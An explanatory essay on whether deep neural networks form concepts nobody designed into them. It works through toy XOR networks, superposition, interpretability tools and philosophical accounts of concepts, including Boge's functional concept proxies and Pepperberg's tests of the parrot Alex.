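# Can deep neural networks develop concepts that nobody designed into them?

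## What goes on inside a trained network?

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure fits to data. Such networks sort photographs, translate between languages and produce the text of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In notation, the network is f_θ(x), where x is the input (the pixels of a photograph, say) and θ is all the adjustable numbers together. The output might be a list of scores for "dog", "cat" and "bridge". Described this way, a network differs from a straight line fitted to a scatter of points mainly in size, since a large network has billions of adjustable numbers instead of two.

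Researchers who look inside trained networks find a unit that becomes active when a picture contains a dog's head, or a pattern of numbers that appears whenever a text mentions a certain bridge. They then tend to speak of the network's "concept" of a dog or a bridge. Anthropic points out in *Decomposing language models into understandable components* that every neuron in a network does simple arithmetic, yet people cannot say why that arithmetic produces the behaviour they see. A trained network can therefore be described as a fitted function or as a system with something like concepts in it, and it is not obvious whether the second description is a discovery about the function or a figure of speech.

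### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network whose task is to report whether exactly one of two lamps is on. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each equal to 1 if its lamp is on and 0 if it is off. Between the inputs and the output sits a layer of two hidden units, "hidden" because their values are neither input nor output. A unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant (the bias), and replaces the total with zero if it is negative. That last step has the name ReLU, for "rectified linear unit". Without some such bend, any stack of layers would collapse into one linear formula, and no linear formula gets all the lamp cases right. The number that comes out is the unit's activation. One set of weights that works is:

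h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

| Lamps on | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Larger networks repeat this pattern. The activations of a layer form a vector, a list of numbers such as (2, 1), which the next layer takes as its input. A network is "deep" if it has many layers. Each layer puts the information into a new format. Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, gives the example of a photograph of his cat. A grid of grey levels makes it easy to calculate the average brightness but hard to find the cat. Finding the edges first would help.

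Someone could set the lamp weights by hand, but training finds weights automatically. It starts with random weights, runs an example through the network, and measures the gap between the output and the correct answer with a loss, such as the squared difference. Then it calculates how much a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss. These slopes make up the gradient, and gradient descent uses them to move every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

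Suppose the lamp network is correct except that the output weight on h₂ is −1 instead of −2. With both lamps on, the output is 2 − 1 = 1, the correct answer is 0, and the squared error is 1. The slope of the error with respect to that weight is 2 × (1 − 0) × h₂ = 2. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves from −1 to −1.2. If no other weight moved, the output would fall to 0.8 and the error to 0.64. The weights leading into h₂ also need correcting, although nobody has specified what h₂ should be. Their corrections are calculated by multiplying the output error by the weight between h₂ and the output. For the weight from the first lamp, the slope is 2 × 1 × (−1) × 1 = −2, so that weight goes up. Passing the error back through the layers like this is called back-propagation, and it is how hidden units acquire their roles.

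### What the designers choose

Look again at h₂. It is active when both lamps are on and at no other time, yet the training data contain no label for "both on", only answers to the question about exactly one. The task does not force this arrangement either. A second set of weights gives the same outputs:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

output = h₁ + h₂

Here one unit responds when only the first lamp is on, the other responds when only the second is on, and no unit responds when both are on. An observer who saw only inputs and outputs could not tell the two networks apart. The random starting weights can affect which one training produces.

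The designers of a real network choose the three things Poldrack lists, which are the architecture (how many units, in what layers, with which connections), the objective that the loss measures, and the learning rule. They also choose the training data. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The designers do not normally decide what a given hidden unit will respond to. A unit or pattern is self-developed if it came to respond to something in training without anyone having specified that thing as a variable, label or module.

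Designers' choices can still influence which features a network learns. In convolutional image networks, each unit takes a weighted average over a small patch of the layer below, an arrangement engineers borrowed from the biology of vision. Poldrack argues that much of these networks' success comes from built-in biases like this one, which happen to match the structure of the physical world. So designers may have made a kind of feature likely even if nobody designed the particular feature.

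Networks were already developing concepts of their own in the mid-1980s, when the method was new. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), a review with a long historical section, reproduces the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's recollection of a network he trained at that time on relationships in a family tree. Given "Charlotte" and "mother", it had to produce "Victoria". Nobody gave it rules of inference. Training turned each word into a vector of learned features, and the interaction between the vectors for "Charlotte" and "mother" produced the vector for "Victoria".

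### A state and what it is about

When both lamps are on, h₂ has the value 1. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. Here the vehicle is the value 1, a number in a computer's memory, and the content is that both lamps are on. Similarly, the lines on a map are vehicles, and the territory is what they are about. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's essay for people who study AI systems, recommends that they adopt this distinction.

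We can ask which units in a trained network carry some piece of information, and in which layer. We can also ask what that information is, such as whether an image network represents dogs or only fluffy-looking things. The second question is often harder. Poldrack describes the same difficulty in brains. The primary visual cortex becomes strongly active when a person sees a natural scene on a computer screen, but that alone doesn't show whether it detects scenes, edges, or images on computer screens. Neuroscientists narrowed it down by breaking the stimulus into simpler parts, eventually showing single lines at various angles.

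Carrying information is also a weak condition. The mercury in a thermometer carries information about temperature even if nothing depends on it. Here, an internal representation is a state inside a system that carries information about something and that the system uses because it carries that information. In the first lamp network, h₂ meets this definition because the output formula subtracts it twice, which gives the right result only because h₂ tracks whether both lamps are on. Meeting this definition may not be enough to make a state a concept.

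The literature on neural networks often uses "feature" both for the part of a network that represents something (the vehicle) and for what it represents (the content). The essay collects examples from two influential papers. Chris Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that early layers "contain features like edge or curve detectors", using the word for parts of the network. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues wrote of neurons that fire for "a specific visual feature, such as the color red", where the feature is a property of the image. Each paper sometimes uses the word in the other sense. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged the problem and considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They leaned toward the third, though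 they conceded that it is slightly circular, and advised against settling on a definition early.

The split persists four years later. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) count "is written in French" as a feature, whereas Barez and colleagues treat a feature as a geometric structure among a network's activations that predicts whether a concept is present and causally affects its expression. "This network has a million features" therefore means different things in different papers. The easiest remedy is to use "feature" only for something inside the network, namely a unit, or a direction in the space of a layer's activations, that responds to some property of the input, and to call what it responds to the property.

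### From single units to directions

A network would be easiest to study if each unit responded to only one concept, such as dogs or bridges. Some units come close to this, but many do not. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats an example that Dreyer and colleagues found in ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. Unit 1929 in its second-to-last layer is highly active for pictures of lipstick and for pictures of wild boars. Researchers call units that respond to unrelated concepts polysemantic.

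The alternative to one unit per concept is a distributed representation, in which a pattern over many units carries the information and each unit takes part in many patterns. These patterns are easier to handle geometrically. If a layer has two units with activations 2 and 1, its state is the point (2, 1) on a plane. An arrow from the origin picks out a direction in that plane, and multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results (the dot product) measures how far the point lies along the arrow. A single unit is the special case in which the arrow lies along an axis.

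Suppose a two-unit layer represents two properties, each as an arrow along one unit's axis. If someone rotates both arrows by 45 degrees, each unit responds to both properties. Shi and colleagues use this case to show that no information is lost, since the arrows are still at right angles and rotating them back restores the original. A unit can therefore respond to a mix of properties simply because the arrows don't line up with the units' axes.

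In some layers, the axes matter because ReLU acts on each unit separately, which encourages features to line up with units. Language models use an architecture called the transformer, in which a vector called the residual stream passes through the network and each layer adds its output to it. Nothing singles out the axes of the residual stream, so features there may lie along any direction.

The working assumption of much current research is that a vector of activations h is approximately a sum of such directions,

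h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each φ is a direction and each α says how strongly it is present for this input. This is the linear representation hypothesis. In its strong version it covers everything a network represents, and in its weak version only some things. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version and substantial evidence against the strong one, including features that occupy curved surfaces and computations that depend on nonlinear combinations. They treat it as a useful approximation.

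### Three features in two dimensions

A plane has room for only two arrows at right angles, so a layer of two units might seem limited to two features. It can hold more if they overlap, and that is superposition. Shi and colleagues work through the case of three. Put three arrows of length 1 in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only the first property is present, the activations are (1, 0). Reading along the three arrows gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative numbers are interference caused by the overlap. A ReLU on the readout sets them to zero, which leaves the correct values, 1, 0 and 0. By symmetry, the same holds when either of the other two properties is present alone.

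When the first and second properties are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the readout after the ReLU is 0.5, 0.5, 0, so the right two properties show up at half strength. When all three are present, the arrows cancel and the activations are (0, 0). They are also (0, 0) when none is present, so no readout could distinguish the two cases.

Whether it helps for properties to share units depends on how often the properties occur together. If each of three properties is present in one input out of a hundred, independently of the others, all three occur together once in a million inputs. Shi and colleagues analyze a smaller case, in which two properties share one unit by pushing it in opposite directions. If each is present with probability p, the expected squared error is 2p², compared with p for a unit that serves one property and ignores the other. Sharing gives a lower error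 whenever p is below one half, and at p = 0.01 the error is fifty times smaller.

Training does produce such arrangements. Elhage and colleagues built networks that compress a list of artificial properties into fewer dimensions and then try to restore the list, with output ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where the columns of W are the arrows. One network had two dimensions for five properties of unequal importance. When the properties were nearly always present, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90 per cent it stored all five, with the arrows forming a pentagon. The same network without the ReLU never stored more properties than it had dimensions. Spaces with many dimensions have far more room, because the number of arrows that can be almost at right angles to one another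 grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Superposition is well established in toy networks, but Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large language models. It predicts polysemantic units, but these have other possible causes. Their survey cites 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues in which such units arose even though there were enough units for each feature to have its own.

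### Probes, sparse autoencoders, ablation and steering

Researchers often use four tools to study these internal states. The tools are simple to describe, but it is harder to judge how far to trust them.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. They run the network on inputs for which they already know the property, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, and record the activations at one layer. They then fit the probe, often a logistic regression, to those activations and the known answers, without changing the network.

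With a sparse autoencoder, researchers don't have to choose a property to look for in advance. It is a second network that rewrites each activation vector h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder turns h into a long list of strengths z, most of them zero, and its decoder D multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results. In the standard version, training minimises ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the sum of the strengths, which discourages using many directions at once. Given enough activations from the layer with three arrows in a plane, a sparse autoencoder with three dictionary entries could in principle recover the arrows. For large language models, the dictionaries run to millions of entries, and researchers then have to work out what each one responds to, usually from the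 inputs that activate it most.

Ablation and steering interfere with the network as it runs. Ablating a unit or direction means setting it to zero, or to its average value, and seeing what the network can no longer do. Setting h₂ to zero in the first lamp network leaves the output correct when no lamps or one lamp is on, but when both are on, the output is 2 instead of 0.

In steering, a researcher changes h while the network processes an input and watches how the output changes. The researcher either adds a multiple of a direction, giving h + αφ, or fixes the direction's strength. With one lamp on, h₂ is normally 0 and the output is 1. Raising h₂ to 0.5 lowers the output to 0, the same as when both lamps are on.

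## What must an internal state do to function as a concept?

Ablation and steering can show that a network uses one of its internal states. Whether that state functions as a concept depends on what conditions a concept must meet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the default view in cognitive science is that concepts are mental representations. Supporters of this view argue that it helps explain how a person can think an unlimited number of different thoughts. Philosophers have proposed very different further conditions, some of which settle whether neural networks can have concepts without any examination of their internal states.

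### Definitions that are too rich or too thin

Donald Davidson argued that thought requires language. Battaglino's *Dominio conceptual en criaturas sin lenguaje* (2013), a paper on whether animals without language can have concepts, lays out Davidson's argument. He held that to believe something, a creature must understand that it could be mistaken, so it needs the concept of a belief. To have that concept, it must have language and be able to interpret what others say. Alasdair MacIntyre objected that animals correct their beliefs all the time when perception contradicts them, which already gives them a rudimentary grasp of true and false. If Davidson was right, an image classifier has no concepts, whatever researchers find inside it. Chatbots produce language, but whether they interpret anyone is disputable.

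Other philosophers, including John Searle, have argued that a state can be about something only if it ultimately depends on consciousness. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, gives an example in which consciousness does seem to help. Someone might imagine a triangle, vary the lengths of its sides, and infer that the angles always add up to the same amount, without being able to put the whole inference into words. But many philosophers accept tacit representations, which guide behaviour without entering consciousness. Boge points out that a rich enough notion of concepts would easily rule out networks, but only by fiat. He finds it more interesting to ask whether networks have concepts under a modest notion.

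A definition of "concept" can also be too weak. If having a concept of X only meant responding differently to Xs than to everything else, a thermostat would have a concept of cold. *What Frege Asked Alex the Parrot* reports that the philosopher Robert Brandom compared parrots to thermostats because he thought neither could grasp the inferential connections between concepts. Someone who understands "red" can infer that a red thing is coloured and not green all over, but a device that merely signals when something red appears can't. Battaglino similarly objects that a criterion based purely on sorting would attribute concepts to very simple organisms with rigid behaviour.

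Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, treats sorting as one of two essential roles of a concept. Anyone who has the concept of a metro can tell, more or less competently, what counts as one. The other role is enabling a person to do things. A child who has learned addition, for example, can solve moderately difficult problems she has never seen before.

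### Recombination and independence from the stimulus

Camp (2009), in *Putting Thoughts to Work*, looked for something shared by philosophers' demanding use of "concept" and psychologists' more permissive one, and settled on systematicity. In her example, an imaginary dog, D, treats another dog, M, sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, and always treats a third dog, N, as a threat. D's behaviour towards M changes although M is still the same dog, so D seems to represent M separately from what M is doing at the moment. D also treats both M and N as threats, so it seems to represent threats separately from either dog.

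With these four representations, D could think of N as a hunting partner even if N has never been one. A dog with three fixed responses (hunt with M, avoid M, avoid N) might have behaved the same way as D until now. But if N became friendly, D could recombine its representations and use everything it already knows about hunting partners, whereas the other dog would have to learn a fourth response from scratch.

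Gareth Evans's generality constraint is a stricter version of this idea. Anyone who can think that *a* is F must also be able to think that *a* is G, for every property G they have an idea of, and that *b* is F, for every other individual *b* they can think about. A thinker with ideas of ten animals and ten properties should be able to think a hundred simple thoughts, including many it has never had reason to think.

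Many animals probably lack full-blown conceptual recombination. Danón (2022), in *Conceptual recombination and stimulus-independence in non-human animals*, explains that Camp distinguished it from a weaker "causal-counterfactual" version and suggested that many animals have only the weaker one. Roughly, an animal with the weaker ability would form a new combination if its circumstances prompted it to, but would not form one on its own initiative.

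Camp also thought that recombination was not enough, because a creature might recombine its representations and still be able to represent only what was in front of it. Concepts should also work when the things they represent are absent. Many animals meet this condition, since they can represent what is at a distant location and find a new route there. Shea (2022), in *Concepts as plug play devices*, adds that people use concepts to work out what to do without being prompted by a current stimulus. He notes that most research on concepts is about categorisation because experimenters normally give participants a stimulus to respond to. Research on networks may have the same bias, since researchers usually study a feature by feeding the network inputs and seeing which ones activate it.

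Quilty-Dunn rejects this condition, arguing that concepts are representations of a certain sort and require no particular abilities. On this view, perceptual representations of objects can be conceptual before a creature is able to use them in inference, and a network could contain a concept that it could do very little with. The position is coherent, but it is about what a state is. We would still have to look at what the state does to find out whether it functions as a concept.

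### Pepperberg's tests of Alex

Alex was an African Grey parrot who could name more than 80 objects in English. In *Acquisition of the same/different concept by an African Grey parrot (Psittacus erithacus)*, Pepperberg (1987) tested whether he also understood "same" and "different". David Premack had proposed that this ability was probably limited to primates. Earlier experiments with pigeons had left room for doubt, because some pigeons that learned to choose the match for a sample had learned little about the option that didn't match.

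A trainer showed Alex two objects and asked "What's same?" or "What's different?" For a yellow rawhide pentagon and a grey wooden pentagon, the right answer to "What's same?" was "shape". He had to name the category, so "yellow" or "wood" would have been wrong. His three category words were "color", "shape" and "mah-mah" (matter).

Pepperberg trained Alex on same and different using only objects that were red, green or blue, triangular or square, and made of rawhide or wood. She tested him with other objects, some completely new to him. To reduce the risk of accidental cues, the people who ran the tests had never trained him on same and different, and a student who took no part in the testing chose the pairs. Each session mixed one or two questions about same and different with questions on other subjects, such as how many objects there were.

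Alex was right about 69.7 to 76.6 per cent of the time for new pairs of familiar objects, and 82.3 to 85 per cent of the time for pairs that included unfamiliar combinations of colour, shape and material. When only one of the three category words fits, choosing among them at random would be right a third of the time. He can't have been relying on memorised pairs, because he did at least as well with objects he didn't know. Additional trials showed that his answers depended on the question as well as the objects, so he wasn't just naming whichever category stood out.

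Newen and Bartels (2007), in *Animal minds and the possession of concepts*, drew on studies like this to propose criteria for having a concept. To have the concept red, a creature must represent red stably across different objects and be able to represent other properties of the same objects. It must be able to pick out the colour without the stimulus forcing it to. It must also have what they call a minimal semantic net, in which red is classed as a colour and not, say, as a danger warning. According to Boge, this net must include at least one contrasting colour and two contrasting properties of another type, such as square and triangular. Red can combine with square or triangular but not with green, so a creature with this net has some grasp of which combinations are possible.

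Battaglino argues that Alex meets all four criteria. He could give different answers about the same green wooden triangle, depending on what the trainer asked. She contrasts him with Rico, a dog who could learn names for up to 200 objects. Rico's ability to identify particular objects doesn't show that he grouped them by colour or material.

The criterion about stimuli is weaker than Camp's. An image classifier's activations are a fixed function of the image it receives, so it cannot think about dogs without a picture. But a network given a picture and a question could show the limited independence that Alex showed if the question determined which property of the picture it used. Newen and Bartels consider their criteria met when attributing the abilities to a system is the most fruitful way to explain its behaviour. For a network, the rival explanation is usually that it has learned statistical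 correlations, and Boge thinks this often explains the behaviour just as well.

Andy Clark, in a 1993 book that Boge draws on, required a system to be able to systematically adapt its original way of solving a problem to a new kind of case, not just apply old knowledge to new examples. For someone who has learned to recognise dogs in photographs from their ears, fur and legs, an unfamiliar breed is a new example of the same problem. If this person sees prints in the snow and works out that a three-legged dog has passed by, they have reorganised what they know, using the connection between dogs and legs to reason from tracks to an animal they can't see. A network might classify photographs well without ever having formed that connection. Clark therefore denied that a system has concepts just because people can interpret its states in terms of concepts.

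### When is a state mistaken?

If someone sees a sheep in fog and thinks "dog", they have misapplied a concept. To call this a mistake, we need a standard of correctness independent of the person's response. If "dog" applied to whatever made them think "dog", they could never be wrong.

The lamp network shows why such a standard is hard to find inside a network. Its hidden unit h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 when both lamps are on and 0 otherwise. Suppose somebody fits the first lamp with a bulb twice as bright, so that x₁ = 2. With the second lamp off, h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1, and the output is 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. This is wrong, because exactly one lamp is on. The arithmetic doesn't settle whether h₂ misrepresented both lamps as being on, or correctly represented the total brightness, which the rest of the network then used badly.

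Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss two possible sources of a standard for applying a concept correctly. Some philosophers think it is enough that other people can judge each use right or wrong. Language models plausibly meet this condition, since people assess their outputs during and after training. But a thermostat meets it too, because its owner can judge that it has the temperature wrong. The condition therefore does little to separate concepts from simple sorting.

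Other philosophers, including Ruth Millikan, appeal to function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping explains why animals with hearts survived. A heart that doesn't pump is defective even if it has never pumped. Similarly, a state whose function is to represent dogs is in error whenever a sheep activates it, no matter how often that happens.

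Beckmann and Queloz report that Mollo and Millière extend this account to language models. A state acquires a function by having been selected for certain effects, and training is a form of selection. If gradient descent produced h₂, the unit has its role because of what it contributed to correct answers, even if no researcher ever examines it.

Selection may not determine what a state is supposed to represent. With ordinary bulbs, "both lamps are on" and "the total brightness is above 1" are true in the same cases, so training would have produced the same unit whichever of the two it was meant to track. A defender of the account could reply that the unit's function concerns lamps because the loss measured answers to a question about lamps. This reply seems reasonable when people have supplied labels that answer a clear question, but it is harder to apply to a language model, whose basic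 training task is to predict the next piece of text. Boge rejects the idea more generally. He thinks a network's patterns have no conditions of success except those that come from the training procedure, which stops close to a minimum of the loss.

Colin Allen, in a criterion that Battaglino quotes, considers it reasonable to credit an organism with a concept of X if it can tell Xs from other things, detect some of its own errors in doing so, and learn to do better as a result. Networks improve after errors in training, but the training procedure, not the network, detects those errors through its loss function. After training, the weights usually stay fixed. A network could therefore have states with a function in Millikan's sense and still fail Allen's test.

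### Boge's functional concept proxies

Boge proposes the category of "functional proxies" for states that function as concepts only some of the time. Someone who votes for you by proxy at a meeting fills your role there but not your other roles in the organisation. A functional proxy fills causal roles, such as those of a concept. For example, a person's concept of a dog might cause them to say "look, a cute dog" and to infer that the animal may obey if they say "sit".

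Boge defines a functional concept proxy relative to a set of tasks, T. A state x is a functional concept proxy relative to T if and only if it meets both of these conditions:

- In every task in T, x plays all the same causal roles as a concept y.
- In at least one task outside T, x does not play all the roles that y plays.

Here y is a relatively stable and revisable mental representation that we posit to explain certain cognitive phenomena and successful behaviour in whoever has it. Boge writes of "any" such representation, but he must mean that x stands in for one particular concept, such as *tree*, because no state could stand in for every concept at once.

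The tasks in T can include sorting things into given classes, finding new classes, and drawing general conclusions from examples. The definition doesn't specify which of these T contains, so the claim "This unit is a proxy for *dog*" is incomplete until someone names the tasks.

In the lamp network, let T consist of reporting whether exactly one lamp is on, for each of the four combinations of ordinary bulbs. Let y be a person's concept of both lamps being on. When both lamps are on, the person applies y and concludes that the answer is no, while h₂ becomes active and lowers the output from 2 to 0, which also means no. In the other three cases, the person doesn't apply y and h₂ is 0, so h₂ passes everywhere in T.

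The brighter bulb provides a task outside T. A person who sees that the second lamp is off doesn't think that both are on, and answers correctly. But h₂ is active and makes the network's output wrong, so h₂ is a functional concept proxy for "both lamps are on", relative to T. If nobody fitted a brighter bulb, the network would keep answering correctly, and an observer might never discover the difference between h₂ and the concept.

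Boge made the definition permissive on purpose. He accepts that an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a functional concept proxy for *person*. How wide T is and how the system acquired the state therefore matter more than merely having a proxy. Boge would accept good performance as a reason to posit a proxy even if researchers haven't located the state, just as we attribute concepts to people without finding them in their brains. A network might also use a proxy to succeed at tasks where no human concept helps, so proxies aren't always inferior to human concepts.

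### Would human concepts count as proxies?

The definition requires x to fail at some task, but that failure can't be enough to make x a mere proxy. People's concepts also fail at some tasks, so by that standard people would have no concepts either.

Taken literally, the definition avoids this result because it depends on how x compares with y, not on whether either leads to the right answer. When a person mistakes a sheep for a dog in fog, the mistake is part of the causal role of their concept. Nothing can differ from itself in its causal roles, so a person's concept is never a proxy for itself.

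A problem arises when we compare one person with another. Freiesleben describes a child who can add positive numbers but makes mistakes when one of the numbers is negative. Whatever the child has in her head functions like an adult's concept of addition, but only for sums of positive numbers, so it seems to be a functional concept proxy for the adult's concept. Most adults can't add matrices, so their concept would in turn be a proxy for a mathematician's. Boge allows that some organisms, perhaps plants, might have proxies rather than concepts, but he can hardly have meant to include nearly all non-experts.

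Freiesleben would say that the child has learned the concept to some degree. If that is right, we could also ask how much of a concept a network has learned, without drawing a sharp line between concepts and proxies.

Boge can reply to this, because he also describes the kind of failure that reveals a proxy. Changing the task slightly should show that the state lacks connections to other concept-like representations, or that it is connected to things with no meaning at all. The child's difficulty with negative numbers is different, because a few lessons could extend her concept and connect it to others, such as debt or temperatures below zero. Boge quotes a similar example from Gadi Singer of Intel Labs, about biology students who begin a course knowing only that "epigenetics" sounds like "genetics". Their concept grows as they connect it with other things they learn. Whether networks fail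 in the ways Boge describes is an empirical question.

This reply seems to me the best way to keep people out of the category, but it makes the distinction between concepts and proxies depend on a judgment about which failures matter, and the definition's two conditions don't include that judgment. The second condition is also much easier to confirm than to refute. One failure can show that a state is a proxy, but no number of successes can rule it out, because the state might still fail at a task nobody has tried. It is more informative to ask which of a concept's functions a state performs, and in which tasks.

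### Six concept roles

A concept role is a piece of work that a concept does in thought. The accounts above suggest six, and a state may play some of them and not others:

- Sorting: the state responds to things that have the property, including unfamiliar ones, and not to things that lack it.
- Causal work: the system's inferences and behaviour depend on the state in ways that fit the property.
- Recombination: the state can combine with many others, as *threat* can combine with M or with N.
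- Stimulus independence: the system can use the state when the present input doesn't force it to, and ideally when the thing in question is absent.
- Possible error: there is a standard by which the state can be active when it shouldn't be.
- Revision: the system can correct the state and connect it to new ones, while it remains stable enough to use again.

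## How does a learned feature differ from a variable written into a regression?

A variable in an ordinary statistical model can play at least two of these roles, sorting and causal work. A referee of Boge's paper asked whether a linear regression with a term for "socio-economic status" would have a functional concept proxy for socio-economic status. Boge replied, "Presumably yes, but because we have put it in by hand". He argued that deep neural networks differ because they can develop proxies themselves.

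Suppose a researcher predicts pupils' exam scores with this formula:

score = 40 + 5 × (socio-economic status) + 2 × (weekly hours of study)

The researcher gives each pupil a status between 0 and 4, based on the parents' income, education and occupation. This variable sorts pupils at least roughly by socio-economic status, including pupils who weren't in the original data. It also affects the predictions. A pupil with a status of 3 who studies for five hours a week has a predicted score of 40 + 15 + 10 = 65. Ablating the variable by setting it to zero lowers the prediction to 50, and steering it up by one point raises the prediction to 70. An investigator who found a hidden unit in a neural network that behaved like this might well report a feature for socio-economic status.

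Simple tests of function therefore can't distinguish a handcrafted variable from a learned feature. The two differ in origin. Someone decided that status mattered, defined it, measured it and put it in the formula before the fitting began. The fitting only set its coefficient to 5.

### Doors, blocks and arches

Boge likewise told the referee that people had built the automatic door's proxy for *person* into it. He added that a door trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward, might conceivably develop proxies for things nobody had designed it to recognise, though we would need evidence that it had.

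Another of the referee's examples was SHRDLU, an early program by Terry Winograd that simulated a robot arm moving blocks. A person could type commands or ask questions, such as whether a block can support a pyramid, and SHRDLU could work out which of several possible objects "it" referred to. Boge allows that SHRDLU may have had proxies for *block* and *pyramid*, but says any system might have such proxies if its programmers put them there. He doubts that its ability to draw new conclusions about pyramids amounts to developing a proxy from scratch.

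Boge himself raises a harder case, Patrick Winston's arch-learning program. The program received examples of arches and of structures that weren't arches, and constructed a formal description of an arch that nobody had given it. But the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus pointed out that it started with a list of relations to build from, including "left-of", "standing", "above" and "supported by". Boge offers two interpretations. Perhaps the programmers had implicitly put the proxy in, since the program only assembled descriptions it already had. Or perhaps the program did develop a proxy, but could never have developed one for anything its list didn't cover.

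The first interpretation seems too strict. The lamp network's inputs mean "first lamp on" and "second lamp on", and its hidden unit h₂ combines them into "both lamps on". If combining supplied descriptions never counts as development, then h₂ was designed too. An image classifier can also only combine its inputs, although these are pixel brightness values, none of which is close in meaning to "dog". The second interpretation is easier to defend. It holds that these systems differ in how far the result can be from the inputs in meaning, so self-development comes in degrees.

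### Fixed and learned features

A regression has the form

y = b₀ + b₁φ₁(x) + b₂φ₂(x) + …

where each φ is a function of the input that the modeller has chosen, such as a pupil's socio-economic status. The φs can be as complicated as the modeller likes. The regression is "linear" because it multiplies each φ by a coefficient b and adds up the results. Fitting changes the coefficients and leaves the φs alone.

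A neural network with a linear output has almost the same form:

y = b₀ + b₁φ₁(x; θ) + b₂φ₂(x; θ) + …

Here the φs are the activations of the last hidden layer. They depend on the earlier weights, θ, and training fits θ together with the coefficients. The network's last layer is therefore a regression whose variables changed during fitting.

*Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, lists three ways to obtain φ, the function that turns inputs into features. A modeller can use a very generic φ, design one by hand, or learn it. Before deep learning, hand design was the main approach and took decades of work in each field, such as speech recognition or computer vision. With learning, the designer only needs to find a suitable family of functions.

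The disadvantage is that the loss is no longer convex, or bowl-shaped, so two training runs of the same network can end with different φs and different predictions. Least squares, by contrast, always gives the same predictions when fit to the same variables and data.

The lamp task, which computer scientists call XOR or "exclusive or", shows what a learned φ can contribute. Suppose we fit the regression y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ to its four cases. The correct answers are 0 and 1 when the first lamp is off, and 1 and 0 when it is on. They average 0.5 either way, so the first lamp's state doesn't help a linear formula, and neither does the second's. The best fit has b₁ = b₂ = 0 and predicts 0.5 for every case.

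The lamp network's hidden units solve this by moving both one-lamp cases to the same point, (1, 0). A linear formula, y = h₁ − 2h₂, then gets all four cases right.

A statistician could also solve the problem without a network, by adding the product of the two inputs to the regression:

y = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

The product is 1 when both lamps are on and 0 otherwise, like h₂, and it has the same coefficient, −2. For these four inputs, the two models match term by term. The only difference is that the statistician wrote in the variable for "both", whereas gradient descent could have produced h₂. The textbook uses these weights to keep the example readable. Training would usually produce less tidy ones, and might produce the solution with no unit for "both".

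In the case of the brighter bulb, where x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0, h₂ is active but x₁x₂ is 0. The regression's output of 2 is also wrong, but its variable for "both" is right. So a handcrafted variable can match a concept better than a learned feature.

A researcher also defines what a handcrafted variable is supposed to match. If the researcher predicting exam scores enters the wrong income for a pupil's parents, that pupil's status is wrong by that definition. A learned feature doesn't come with a definition, so any standard of correctness has to come from elsewhere, such as the function the feature acquired in training.

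### Duede's objection to reading meanings into units

Duede (2023) says in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* that nearly every variable in an ordinary least squares regression corresponds to some aspect of what the researcher is modelling. A network's inputs and outputs also have clear meanings, such as a person's height in centimetres, but Duede thinks we have no good reason to assume that its hidden units and weights do.

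One of Duede's examples is a 2018 study of a network that predicted a property of materials from their chemical elements. The researchers observed that its first layer grouped elements by their position in the periodic table and that later layers were more related to interactions between elements. They concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of the field. Duede objects that the fact that each layer mathematically transforms the one before doesn't by itself show that layers combine simple concepts into more complex ones.

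He also argues that if information is spread over the whole network, adding one training example, changing the learning rate or training again would alter what every unit contributes. On this view, we shouldn't expect individual units to have stable meanings.

Duede's argument is strongest against anyone who assumes that hidden units must have meanings because regression variables do. It is weaker against someone who has tested a particular feature, because a second training run could yield different weights and still produce something that responds to the same property, perhaps as a direction across many units. Duede also asks whether parts of a network correspond to parts of the world, as parts of a scientific model do. He considers it trivial that networks have representations in the functional sense, in which a pattern of activations has identifiable effects on behaviour. The functional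 sense matters most for whether a feature plays the role of a concept.

### Are networks special because they can approximate anything?

Boge contrasts networks with the Rydberg formula, which gives the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits and has one adjustable constant. He thinks it makes no sense to say that this formula develops concepts, or even proxies for them, when someone fits it to data. He says the same of a complicated multivariate probability distribution.

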